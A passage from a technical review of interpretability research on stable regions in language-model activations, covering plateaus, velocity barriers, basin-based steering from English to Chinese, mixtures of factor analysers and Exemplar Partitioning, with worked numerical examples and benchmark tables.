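Neurons also switched on and off more often at the boundary. GPT-2 uses the smooth GELU function, so the researchers counted a neuron as on if its output was above zero. They counted the neurons that switched between each pair of neighbouring steps and divided that count by the distance between the two inputs to the MLP. This density rose moderately at the boundary, but showed no such rise for a pair of prompts without plateaus.

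Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates changed sign between the ends of a path, but did not show where along it the changes occurred. The GPT-2 result suggests that the changes are concentrated at the boundary, as the polytope lens would predict. But their density rises only moderately there, so gates also switch elsewhere, and the edge of a plateau is unlikely to coincide with any single polytope border.

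### How small effects compound

According to Shinkle and Heimersheim, the sensitivities of successive layers roughly multiply, so a sharp boundary can form without any single layer creating an abrupt change. If each layer multiplied the distance between two neighbouring activations by 1.3 near a boundary and by 0.9 inside a plateau, ten layers would multiply it by about 14 near the boundary and 0.35 inside the plateau.

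| Layers | Distance near the boundary | Distance inside the plateau | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 0.35 | 40 |

After ten layers, two activations that started near the boundary are about 40 times as far apart as two that started equally close together inside the plateau. This explains why the curves become sharper when more layers lie between the interpolation and the recording.

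The example treats sensitivity as a single number. In a real network, the Jacobian of several layers is the product of their individual Jacobians, and one layer can shrink a direction that the previous layer stretched, so large norms don't necessarily compound. The example also assumes that an activation near the boundary in one layer stays near it in the next. In GPT-2 Large, the peaks occurred at about the same place on the path in every layer, which supports this assumption.

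A plateau can appear on a relative scale even if disturbances don't shrink. If each layer multiplies a disturbance by 1.3 at the region's edge and by 1.0 inside it, the ratio after ten layers is about 14. The output would look much flatter inside the region than at its edge, even though a disturbance inside would reach the last layer at its original size. Researchers therefore can't use relative distances alone to show that layers correct errors, because error correction requires disturbances to become smaller.

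*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a proposal for a student thesis, defines the plateau of an activation a as the largest connected region containing a in which every output lies within a chosen radius r of a's output, f(a). The plateau can grow as r increases, so it has no size until the researcher chooses r. Every activation has a plateau under this definition, because a network is a continuous function and small enough changes to the activation move its output by less than r. As Nonaka notes, this is also true of a network with random weights. The existence of a plateau is therefore not evidence of learning, and such evidence has to come from how wide the plateaus are and how steeply the output changes between them.

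### Magnification near decision boundaries

Image classifiers develop a similar pattern during training. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured how much a network enlarges a tiny patch of its input space. If J is the Jacobian from the input to a hidden layer, the magnification is

√det(JᵀJ).

With two inputs, the magnification is the factor by which the network scales the area of a very small square. If the network stretches one side to three times its length and halves the other, the magnification is 1.5.

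In the first experiments, small networks learned to classify points by which side of a wavy line they were on. Before training, magnification was not clearly related to the line. After training, it was highest close to the line, and in a network with three hidden layers the contrast between high and low magnification increased from layer to layer. In a network that classified handwritten digits, magnification along a path from an image of a 7 to an image of a 6 rose near the middle, roughly where the predicted digit changed.

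They found the same pattern in ResNet-34, an image classifier with residual connections, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Magnification was highest at the network's own decision boundaries, where the predicted class changed, including boundaries that were incorrect. The contrast again increased with depth. Slices between three correctly classified images of the same class showed no such expansion.

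These results support the account of plateaus by showing that training concentrates sensitivity at the borders between a network's answers, and that this effect builds up over layers. A language model's possible answers also form a fixed set, the tokens in its vocabulary, so the comparison is reasonable. But the networks were small, and the researchers could examine the larger ones only along paths and two-dimensional slices through the space of images.

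Networks may not need labels to develop magnification near class boundaries. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found similar peaks in a network trained with Barlow Twins, which uses no class labels, after fitting a simple classifier to its features to locate the boundaries. They found no clear pattern with SimCLR, another method without labels. They suspect that ordinary distance is the wrong measure for SimCLR because the method rescales the features, but the contrast between the two methods means that learning useful features doesn't automatically produce this magnification.

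### Layers that cancel each other's updates

A layer brings two activations closer together only if its updates oppose the difference between them. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related form of opposition in five of the seven language model families they examined. They measured the cosine similarity between the vector each layer adds to the residual stream and the vector the next layer adds. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The average was about −0.2, and some values were as low as −0.4. For unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the similarity would rarely be more than 0.05 away from 0.

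The second layer responds to the first. In an intervention, doubling the first layer's contribution made the second layer's update oppose it more strongly, and reducing the contribution weakened the opposition. MLPs did most of the cancelling.

To see what the next layer cancels, Patrawala and colleagues symmetrized the Jacobian of its update and looked for directions along which a change to the input changes the update by λ times as much. The residual stream keeps 1 + λ of the change, so the change disappears if λ is −1 and grows by half if λ is 0.5. They selected the 50 directions along which the previous layer's contribution was largest, which together accounted for at least 15 percent of its variance. In pairs of layers that opposed each other, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the second layer removes some parts of the first layer's contribution almost completely and strengthens others.

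This is one concrete way for layers to erase some differences and enlarge others. But it cannot explain plateaus in general, because Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation between adjacent layers in GPT-2, the model with the most detailed evidence linking plateaus to MLPs. They also measured λ only at activations from ordinary text, not along paths between them, so it is unknown whether λ changes at a plateau's edge.

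*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) analysed Jacobians and found that attention and MLPs expand small disturbances, while normalisation and residual connections counteract the expansion. This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-2's plateaus depend on MLPs and survive without LayerNorm.

The results are compatible if the MLPs expand distances everywhere, but unevenly. If each layer expanded distances by a factor of 1.3 near a boundary and 1.1 elsewhere, the total expansion after ten layers would be about five times as large near the boundary. Normalisation could shrink all distances by the same factor, which would limit the overall growth without changing this ratio. The MLPs would then determine where the boundaries lie, and normalisation would keep the model from becoming too sensitive. This is only one possible explanation, and testing it would require both kinds of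 measurement in the same model.

### Circular paths through activation space

Finlayson and colleagues examined models from the Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families using circular paths. Their circle is centred at the origin and passes through a chosen activation x:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is another vector of length 1, perpendicular to x. The path starts at x at 0°, points along u at 90°, and reaches −x at 180°. Every vector on the circle has the same length, so any difference in how the layers change them comes from direction. The researchers had also tried straight paths, but the vectors far out along them were so long that the layers' updates hardly varied with position.

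They passed every point on the circle through a block of one or more layers, f, to get an output curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)), and measured its norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input, and speed is the length of the derivative of η with respect to θ. The block spreads neighbouring points further apart where speed is high than where it is low. A basin here is a dip in the speed curve.

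Norm growth and speed can be quite different. For example, if a block doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, a circle that starts at x = (1, 0) and turns towards u = (0, 1) has the output (2 cos θ, 0.5 sin θ). At 0°, norm growth is 2 and speed is 0.5, so the activation becomes longer while its neighbours on the circle move closer to it. At 90°, norm growth is 0.5 and speed is 2.

### Comparing natural and synthetic activations

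Finding a basin around an activation from real text is not very informative if any vector of similar size has one too. So Finlayson and colleagues generated three kinds of synthetic activation, each preserving different statistics of activations from real text.

- Norm-matched activations point in random directions but have lengths with the same mean and variance as those of natural activations.
- Shuffled activations keep the values found in each coordinate but mix them between activations. For example, shuffling (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30) could give (2, 30), (3, 10) and (1, 20). Each coordinate has the same values as before, but the relationship between coordinates is gone.
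- Gaussian activations come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations, so they also preserve how pairs of coordinates vary together.

Natural activations lay in a region of modest norm growth surrounded by regions of much higher growth, often on a small peak within the low-growth region. Shuffled and Gaussian activations also lay in such a region, but generally without the small peak, and at many layers their norms shrank instead of growing. Norm-matched activations did not lie in such a region.

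Here, AUROC measures how well norm growth alone separates natural from synthetic activations. It is the probability that norm growth ranks a randomly chosen natural activation above a randomly chosen synthetic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For synthetic Gaussian activations, the highest values were 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B.

Those are the best layers for each model. The separation was strong in much of each network but much weaker at some other layers, falling to 0.555 at layer 31 of Llama and to 0.478, no better than chance, at layer 36 of Qwen.

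Finlayson and colleagues also inserted synthetic activations at various layers and followed them through the rest of the model. The norm growth of these activations gradually approached that of natural ones. When they placed a new circle through one of the norm-matched vectors at each layer, the vector moved into a low-growth region almost immediately. A shuffled activation took longer but eventually reached a small peak like those around natural activations. These observations resemble error correction more than a flat curve does, because the activation itself becomes more typical in at least one respect. They do not show that the activation acquires the content of any particular text.

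### Barriers between pairs

Speed around a single activation was less informative. Natural activations lay in basins, with peaks at about 90° on either side, but the speed curves of single layers did not differ significantly between natural and synthetic activations. Such a basin is weak evidence because the toy block above also has its lowest speed at 0° and its highest at 90°, although it only stretches one coordinate and shrinks the other.

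The researchers saw the difference when they drew a circle through two activations and passed it through several layers. When both activations were natural, speed was low near each one and peaked between them. They call this peak a velocity barrier. Pairs of synthetic activations usually shared a single basin.

A linear block cannot produce such a barrier between two activations less than 180° apart, because the square of the speed along a circle is then a constant plus a wave that repeats every 180°, so its minima are 180° apart. In the maps that Finlayson and colleagues drew for sets of three activations, the basins fit within one half of the sphere. Separate minima this close together must come from the nonlinear parts of the layers.

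The researchers tested how well barrier height distinguished natural pairs of activations from synthetic ones, using a new sample of 128 natural pairs. The height was zero if two activations shared a basin. The AUROC ranged from 0.938 for Gaussian activations in Qwen to 0.996 for shuffled activations in OLMo. The Gaussian activations have the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, so the barriers must depend on structure in the natural activations beyond those two statistics.

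This is the best evidence so far that regions are part of the model's computation and not a product of the analysis, because finding them did not require labeling or clustering the activations. But the natural activations came from random positions in random documents, so most pairs probably differed in many ways, and we can't tell from a barrier between them which difference matters. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as the same token in slightly different contexts.

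### Steering from English to Chinese

Steering means adding a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues used steering to test whether basins affect the output. They recorded activations at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B on English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles, then averaged them for each language. They subtracted the English average from the Chinese average to get a vector for steering from English to Chinese.

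Activations from each language fell into a separate basin in the plane defined by the Chinese and Greek steering directions, and the English basin was the largest. When the researchers removed the preceding text and moved activations along the English–Chinese direction, the model produced English tokens from one basin and Chinese tokens from the other.

If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, a fixed strength will sometimes move it too little or too far. The researchers therefore chose the strength separately for each activation. They computed the speed along the steering direction, located the basin containing the original activation, and moved the activation to the deepest minimum beyond that basin, up to a maximum strength. If the only other minimum lay in the opposite direction, which often happened when the output was already Chinese, they did not steer. In the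 remaining cases, fewer than 0.5 percent, they used a fixed strength.

They compared this adaptive method with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 English activations, and with an "oracle" that checked the output to choose the best strength for each activation. They tested the methods on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia, the source of the tuning data, and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web pages from which they had removed Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the most probable next token was non-Chinese or Chinese. In the remaining cases, that token was one that does not indicate a language, such as punctuation.

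| Method | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, FineWeb | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed strength | 11.18 | 8.18 | 68.07 | 74.81 |
| Adaptive strength | 10.55 | 6.61 | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Oracle | 4.43 | 3.92 | 79.13 | 82.36 |

The headline results come from FineWeb, the out-of-distribution test, where non-Chinese tokens fell by 19 percent (1.57 percentage points) and Chinese tokens rose by 4 percent (3.13 percentage points). On Wikipedia, the relative changes were only about 6 percent and 1.5 percent. All the differences were statistically significant.

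The adaptive method closed more than a third of the gap between the tuned method and the oracle on FineWeb, but less than a tenth of it on Wikipedia. Basins therefore contain useful information about how far to move an activation, especially on unfamiliar text, though most of the gap remains. The test measured only the next token, not whether the model went on to write good Chinese.

The researchers changed the activation and observed the output, so this is causal evidence, unlike a map of speed. It is less clear that the basins account for the improvement, because only the adaptive method and the oracle varied the strength from one activation to the next. A simpler rule, such as moving each activation to the same position relative to the Chinese average, might do as well. Comparing the adaptive method with that rule would test whether the speed minimum matters or whether any sensible adjustment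 would help.

### Whether the basins attract activations

Finlayson and colleagues call these regions attracting basins. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states that nearby states approach as the system runs. Low speed does not show that activations converge in this way, because the researchers were mainly interested in how expansion differs between regions. If layers doubled distances at a barrier and increased them by 10 percent inside a basin, the speed curve would dip in the basin even though activations there were moving apart. The convergence of synthetic activations towards natural norm growth is better evidence of attraction, but it concerns only an activation's norm, not its position.

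Other limits come from the experimental setup. To isolate the effect of the MLPs, some tests removed all the preceding text except the marker that begins a sequence, though norm growth looked similar with the text restored. Several of the clearest plots show selected layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama, and the test of adaptive steering covered only one pair of languages. These choices are reasonable for exploratory work, but the results do not establish that most concepts have their own basins.

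In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) had earlier described attractor-like behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They pooled activations from all layers and found the two directions along which these varied most. They then replaced one prompt's activation with points on a grid in the plane of those directions, and observed where the remaining layers moved each point. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activation tended to return towards its original path. Recovery was poor at layer 0 and worse at layer 31. The abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the "lower layers", but in these tests it was clearest in the middle layers.

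Their result concerns a different kind of stability from that created by velocity barriers, which keep natural activations apart. If every activation returned to one common path, the differences between texts would disappear. The plane also covers only two of 4,096 dimensions, and since the researchers fitted it to all layers together, an activation's position in it may reflect its depth in the network more than its content. An activation could return to the usual path in this plane and still end up in the wrong basin. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large replacements may not show how a model responds to subtler changes.

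Layers might resist disturbances for several reasons. Error correction would help a model that computes with features in superposition, where interference constantly introduces small errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness acquired in training. They also suggest that natural activations may lie on a lower-dimensional surface and that layers return disturbed activations to it. In that case, a disturbance along the surface could persist while one off the surface would fade, so a region could be stable against random noise but sensitive to changes in the text's meaning.

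## Regions drawn from where activations lie

Researchers find plateaus and basins by running altered activations through the later layers of a model. Both Shafran et al. and Rumbelow instead draw regions around clusters of activations from ordinary text. They assume that a network represents similar things with nearby activations.

The main attraction of this approach is that it assumes little about the form a concept takes. An SAE has to represent every activation as a sum of directions. If the activations for a concept lay along a curve, the SAE would need many directions to cover it and would not show that they belong together. A chain of neighbouring regions could follow the curve. Shafran and colleagues argue that methods based on single directions overlook concepts with this kind of shape.

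Each region of this kind also comes with example inputs, the texts that produced its activations. A researcher doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. In an online discussion of her method, Rumbelow gave the contrasting example of a probe for harmfulness, a classifier trained on labelled activations, which could miss any kind of harmfulness that its designer had not thought to include. SAEs don't require this advance knowledge either, but training them takes a lot of computation. Rumbelow built a partition of 5,796 regions from 3.6 million activations. The SAE she compared it with was trained on 4 billion, about 1,100 times as many. Her method may not reduce computation by the same factor, because it also has to calculate many distances, but it needs no gradient descent.

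### A mixture of Gaussian regions

Shafran and colleagues used a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s that they believe nobody had applied to language models before. It treats the density of activations as a weighted sum of K Gaussians, or bell-shaped clouds of points:

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, C_K).

Cloud k is centred at μ_k, and its covariance C_k determines how far it stretches in each direction. The weight π_k is the expected share of activations that come from that cloud.

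A full covariance would be impractical here. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, each region would need about 2.7 million numbers to describe its shape. The mixture therefore uses a low-rank version,

C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ,

where W_k has only ten columns and Ψ is a diagonal table of noise variances that all the regions share. Each cloud can stretch along ten directions of its own, and the model treats everything else as noise.

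This gives a two-part description of an activation:

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z.

The first part says which region the activation is in, and the second says where it lies relative to the centre, using ten coordinates z. To choose the region, the model calculates the probability that each cloud produced the activation:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / [π₁N(x | μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, C_K)].

Suppose a plane contains two regions with equal weights. Each region's W has one column, and the noise variance is 1 in both coordinates. Region 1 has its centre at (4, 1) and W = (2, 0), so its variance is 5 horizontally and 1 vertically. Region 2 has its centre at (8.5, 1.3) and W = (0, 2), so its variance is 1 horizontally and 5 vertically. The activation (6.5, 1.3) is 2.5 from the first centre and only 2.0 from the second, but it belongs to region 1 with a probability of 0.79, because region 1 has more variance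 horizontally. The best estimate of z within region 1 is 1, which gives an offset of (2, 0). The centre plus the offset is (6, 1), and the remaining (0.5, 0.3) is treated as noise.

The borders of these regions are usually curved because the clouds have different shapes. The borders are also soft, meaning that an activation near one can belong to two regions with similar probabilities.

One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers film and television genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre promotes tokens such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Adding one of the region's ten directions promotes "fantasy" and "RPG", and adding another promotes "detective" and "espionage". Single directions should be interpreted with some caution, because it is partly luck when one has a clear meaning. Rotating all ten together leaves the fitted density unchanged. Shafran and colleagues point out that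 only the ten-dimensional subspace is well defined.

They trained twelve mixtures on residual stream activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer they fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, using 100 million activations from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Gradient descent adjusted the centres, shapes and weights to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. This method uses far more resources than Rumbelow's.

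Rebuilding each activation from only its nearest k-means centre gave a squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the mixture's, so the offsets carry information. In the paper's table, the mixture with 32,000 regions had lower error than the SAEs at Gemma's layer 18 and Llama's layer 8 and higher error at the other two layers, although the text states that SAEs had lower error in every setting.

Shafran and colleagues also asked how much of each rebuilt activation a person could interpret. Weighting each part by its length, they judged 96 percent of the mixture's description interpretable, compared with 29 percent for SAEs. But they used different procedures for the two. For the SAEs, a language model checked whether the published description of each active feature related to the text. For the offsets, graduate students checked whether an activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours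 in the region but not with the most distant members. The offset test seems easier, because an offset could pass without anyone having described it beforehand.

### Localisation and steering

A good description of activations may not match anything the model uses. Shafran and colleagues used two kinds of intervention to test whether it does. The first, localisation, tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular variable, so that changing this part changes the model's answer in the expected way. In the RAVEL tasks, the variable is an attribute of an entity, such as its country or language, and the intervention should leave the other attributes alone. In the multiple-choice task, MCQA, the variable is a pointer to the position of the right answer.

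The table shows accuracy in percent. Masking and distributed alignment search (DAS) are supervised methods. Masking learns which existing coordinates to intervene on, while DAS learns a new subspace to intervene on.

| Model and task | SAE | Mixture | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
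| Gemma, MCQA | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE on all eight tasks and beat masking on five. It beat DAS only on the two continent tasks and scored 12 to 21 points below DAS on multiple choice.

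For localisation, Shafran and colleagues fitted separate mixtures of 25 to 250 regions to the benchmark's own training data, instead of using the large mixtures trained on the Pile, and reported the best combination of size and rank. They used labels to select the parts of the mixture that matched each variable. The results show that a mixture fitted to a narrow task can isolate some of the variables in that task. This is a weaker claim than saying that the 32,000 regions of a general-purpose mixture correspond to variables the model uses.

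A single factor analyser, which amounts to one region covering everything, matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only about 35 percent on multiple choice, compared with the mixture's 80.2 and 70.5. In Gemma, using the centres without the offsets hardly changed the RAVEL scores but cut the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. The RAVEL results therefore don't show whether regions are the right unit, since a description without any division into regions did equally well. The multiple-choice results are better evidence for the combination of regions and offsets, because removing either one sharply lowered the scores.

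The second kind of intervention was steering. Instead of adding a direction, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

(1 − α)x + αμ_k.

They applied this to the prompt "I think that", tried 15 strengths and generated eight continuations at each. A language model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the region's or feature's concept. For each of the 250 sampled regions or features, they used the score from its best strength. In Gemma-2-2B, the median score for region centres was roughly twice that for SAE features. In Llama-3.1-8B it was about a third higher, with a weaker result at layer 8. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with region centres or SAE features, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method.

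Region centres did well because they expressed the concept more strongly, though less fluently. In Gemma, their average fluency was between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.97 and 1.00 for SAE features. Their advantage over SAE features was smaller in a preliminary sample of 100 units at Gemma's layer 18, where the average combined score was 0.24 for centres and 0.195 for SAE features, with wide variation in both groups.

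Adding a centre to an activation, as one would add a direction, gave only 0.124. This supports the view that a centre is useful as a location. But steering tests only the centre, because the procedure does not use the region's border. An average of many activations from texts about sleep would probably steer a model towards sleep even if the researcher had drawn the border quite differently.

### Partitioning around exemplars

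Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning, which has no clouds, weights or learned shapes, begins by computing the mean, μ, of a calibration sample of activations and a distance threshold. The threshold is a chosen percentile p of the distances between pairs of activations in the sample. At p = 1, for example, only 1% of pairs are closer together than the threshold. A percentile is easier to compare across layers and models than a fixed distance, because activations are more tightly packed in some layers than in others.

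The method then centres every activation a and scales it to length 1:

φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖.

Only the direction from the mean survives this step. Distance here means cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

The regions come from leader clustering, an old and simple algorithm. The first activation becomes the exemplar of the first region. Each later activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if that exemplar is within the threshold, and otherwise becomes the exemplar of a new region. Rumbelow chose fixed exemplars over running averages because an average drifts as new members arrive, which tends to produce a few giant clusters near the overall mean, and because an average of real activations may not resemble any state the model enters.

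Suppose the activations lie on a circle and the threshold is 30 degrees. The first activation, at 10°, starts region A and becomes its exemplar. The second, at 35°, is 25 degrees from the exemplar, so it joins region A. The third, at 50°, is 40 degrees from the exemplar, so it starts region B. If the activation at 35° had come first, all three would be in one region, so the result depends on the order of the data.

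Construction stops when a whole batch adds no new region. The procedure therefore determines the number of regions, whereas the number of features in an SAE or components in a mixture model must be chosen in advance. In the partitions built from the Pile, a batch is 128 texts of 128 tokens, or 16,384 activations. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and p = 8, Rumbelow got 42 regions from computer code, 62 from mathematics problems and 73 from chat.

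The stopping rule is fairly weak. A kind of activation that occurs once in 50,000 tokens would be missing from any given batch about 72 percent of the time, if its occurrences were independent. Rumbelow notes that later inputs could still create new regions and that she has not measured the effect of waiting longer.

### Voronoi regions

Once construction stops, every new activation goes to its nearest exemplar, however far away that is. This produces a Voronoi partition, in which each region contains all the points closer to its exemplar than to any other. It resembles the post-office map that Ma and Wolfinger used for vocabulary entries, except that distance alone determines the assignment.

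The geometry is simple because the exemplars all have length 1. For a centred and scaled activation x and an exemplar e,

‖x − e‖² = 2 − 2x·e,

so the nearest exemplar is the one with the largest x·e. Two regions meet where x·e₁ = x·e₂, which is a flat cut through the mean. Each region is therefore a cone that extends outwards from μ without limit, and moving an activation directly towards or away from the mean never changes its region. If a network treats strong and weak versions of an activation differently, as the classifier did when Black and colleagues scaled a cougar into a cheetah, this kind of partition may put both in the same place.

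The final regions can also differ slightly from the groups formed during construction. In the example on the circle, the activation at 35° joined region A before region B existed. The border between the two exemplars lies at 30°, so the finished partition would assign that activation to B, although the stored mean of region A still includes it.

Assigning each activation to exactly one region also hides how close it was to other regions. Tyagi, a reader of Rumbelow's work, pointed out that an activation could be roughly equally far from many exemplars. She suggested starting a new region only when an activation lies well beyond the joining threshold of every existing exemplar, and leaving out activations that are too far to join a region but too close to start one. Rumbelow's alternative is to keep each activation's distances to several or all exemplars. This preserves more information, but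 the description then looks less like region membership and more like a list of similarities to directions.

### Detecting concepts

Rumbelow tested her partitions on the part of the AxBench benchmark that measures how well a method detects 500 named concepts in the activations of Gemma-2-2B-it at layer 20. She built the partitions without labels, but used labelled examples to choose, for each concept, the region whose direction best separates texts containing the concept from contrasting texts. The detector then scores new activations by their similarity to that region's mean.

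The average AUROC was 0.937, where chance is 0.5. The best SAE baseline, which also uses labels to choose among its 16,384 features, scored 0.911. Supervised probes scored 0.946, and the best supervised method on the benchmark, ReFT-r1, scored 0.965. Partitions that take far fewer resources to build can therefore supply concept detectors as good as those from a large SAE.

The partition supplies candidate directions, and the result depends a good deal on which direction is used as the detector and how it is scored. Using the exemplar instead of the mean reduced the score to 0.832. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite order at its finest resolution, with 0.881 for exemplars and 0.864 for means.

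This also limits what we can learn about regions from AxBench. A region's mean is a direction, and the detector gives a continuous score for similarity to it, without checking whether the activation falls inside the region. Deleting all the borders after construction and keeping only the means would give exactly the same result. To test membership, a detector would have to give one score to everything inside the region and another to everything outside. The benchmark may also be easy to solve from vocabulary, since a supervised classifier that only counts words scored 0.931.

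### What region membership retains

In a second test, which does use region membership, Rumbelow described each text by the fraction of its tokens that fell into each region, then trained classifiers on these fractions to predict labels such as profession, sentiment, news topic and language. For comparison, she trained the same kind of classifier on the average of the raw activations. The table gives the accuracy for partitions of layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, as a percentage of the raw-activation classifier's accuracy.

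| Percentile p | Regions | Activations used to build | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 0.34 million | 82 |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1.0 million | 85 |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5.0 million | 89 |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15.1 million | 90.5 |

Using 203 regions replaces each token's 2,304 numbers with the index of one region, which takes less than 8 bits. It is impressive that such a crude code retains so much, though the percentages overstate how much. The classifier using raw activations was right 95.9 percent of the time, and the one using 203 regions was right 78.6 percent of the time. If half the examples in each task were positive, guessing would score 50 percent, so the 203 regions would retain about 62 percent of the raw classifier's improvement over guessing. Using 20,295 regions would retain about 80 percent.

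Rumbelow also found that a classifier using a single region reached 98 percent of the accuracy of one using a single raw coordinate. This is a weak baseline, because there is little reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything. When each classifier could use five coordinates, the one using regions fell further behind, with 70.8 percent accuracy against 78.0 percent.

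These results show that region membership carries information about the text, but not that the model uses the regions, since a classifier can exploit any regularity in its inputs. For example, a partition that only grouped tokens by spelling would also help a classifier identify a programming language.

### Finding a hidden word

Rumbelow used region membership for a more demanding task in an experiment with 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each fine-tuned by other researchers to give clues about a secret word without ever using it. For each version, she recorded layer 32 activations from 500 conversations, only at the two formatting tokens that open each reply. She then ran the original model on the same conversations and looked for regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the original.

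To label these candidate regions, she ranked the vocabulary by similarity to each region's mean. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one candidate had the secret word among its top four tokens. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". She found nothing for "rock" or "salt".

Choosing the best candidate required knowing the secret word, although finding the candidates did not. A rule that used only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the fine-tuned model found the word in 13 of the 21. Even so, a partition, unlike a probe, lets a researcher find where the two models differ without guessing the word first.

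### Whether the output is constant inside a region

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability methods, defines a clustering explanation of a model as one that assigns an activation to a cluster and takes the model's behaviour at the cluster's representative as its behaviour for every member. Such an explanation therefore approximates the model by a function that is constant within each region and changes only at the borders.

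Neither method checks this when drawing borders, so replacing all the model's later layers would not change the regions either one produces. A dense cloud could straddle the boundary between two plateaus. A single plateau could also contain hundreds of regions if the later layers ignore differences that separate activations at the recorded layer.

Another of Rumbelow's benchmark results comes closest to testing whether the model's output is constant within a region. She replaced each activation with its projection onto the direction of its region's exemplar, then ran the rest of the model. The partition with 203 regions scored 0.46, on a scale where 1 means that the model predicts the next token as well as it did before the replacement. Using the region means instead of the exemplars gave 0.52. The exemplar version is informative because the replacement normally stays inside the same region,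 so the score would have been close to 1 if the output were constant there.

The low score suggests that the output varies a lot within these coarse regions. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the replacement also shortens the activation and may produce a vector unlike any from real text. Rumbelow reported this measure only for 203 regions, and much smaller regions might score higher.

In the online discussion, Rumbelow wrote that good tests of such methods are "typically causal in nature" and that her own early tests were not yet conclusive. Her later intervention on regions of harmful prompts changed how often models complied, but it replaced components of activations using region means, so it did not test the borders either. A direct test would compare pairs of activations that are the same distance apart, some within one region and some across a border, by running both members of each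 pair through the later layers in the same context. If the pairs across a border produced no larger difference in output, the border would describe how the activations are distributed but have no special role in the model's computation.

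## The case for directions instead of regions

Stable regions could have borders that matter to a network's computation and still be the wrong unit of analysis. The rival view is that the network represents features as directions and its later layers protect those features from small errors, which produces stable regions as a by-product. If so, a list of the features and the points at which they switch on would explain every region.

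### Counting directions and regions

Suppose a model represents colour words by their colour, language and grammatical role, with 10 colours, 5 languages and 4 roles. If each value has its own direction, the model needs 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 directions. Separating every combination takes up to 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 regions. An eleventh colour would add one direction but up to 20 regions. Directions can also describe a combination that never occurred in the recorded text, whereas a partition built from recorded activations would have no region for it.

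Red words are split across 20 of the 200 regions, each limited to one language and one role, so no single region represents red. A researcher would have to already know what those 20 regions have in common to group them.

Larger regions help with colour but not with the other two properties. Let each activation be the sum of 3 units along its colour direction, 2 along its language direction and 1 along its role direction, with all 19 directions perpendicular. The squared distance between two activations then depends on which of the three properties they differ in.

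| Difference | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Role only | 2 |
| Language only | 8 |
| Language and role | 10 |
| Colour only | 18 |

A method that groups activations less than 12 apart on this scale finds ten regions, one for each colour. A threshold of 5 gives 50 regions, one for each pair of colour and language, and a threshold of 1 gives all 200 regions. No threshold gives five regions, one for each language, because the French word for "red" is always closer to the English word for "red" than to the French word for "blue".

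Rumbelow concedes this point about Exemplar Partitioning, her method of building regions around recorded activations. She describes a similar case where coarse regions group words by colour, and finer ones split each colour by language and then by role. The method never recovers any of the three features alone, and the number of regions multiplies at each step. A label usually describes whatever a region's members share most strongly, so it can omit weaker features even after the regions have separated them.

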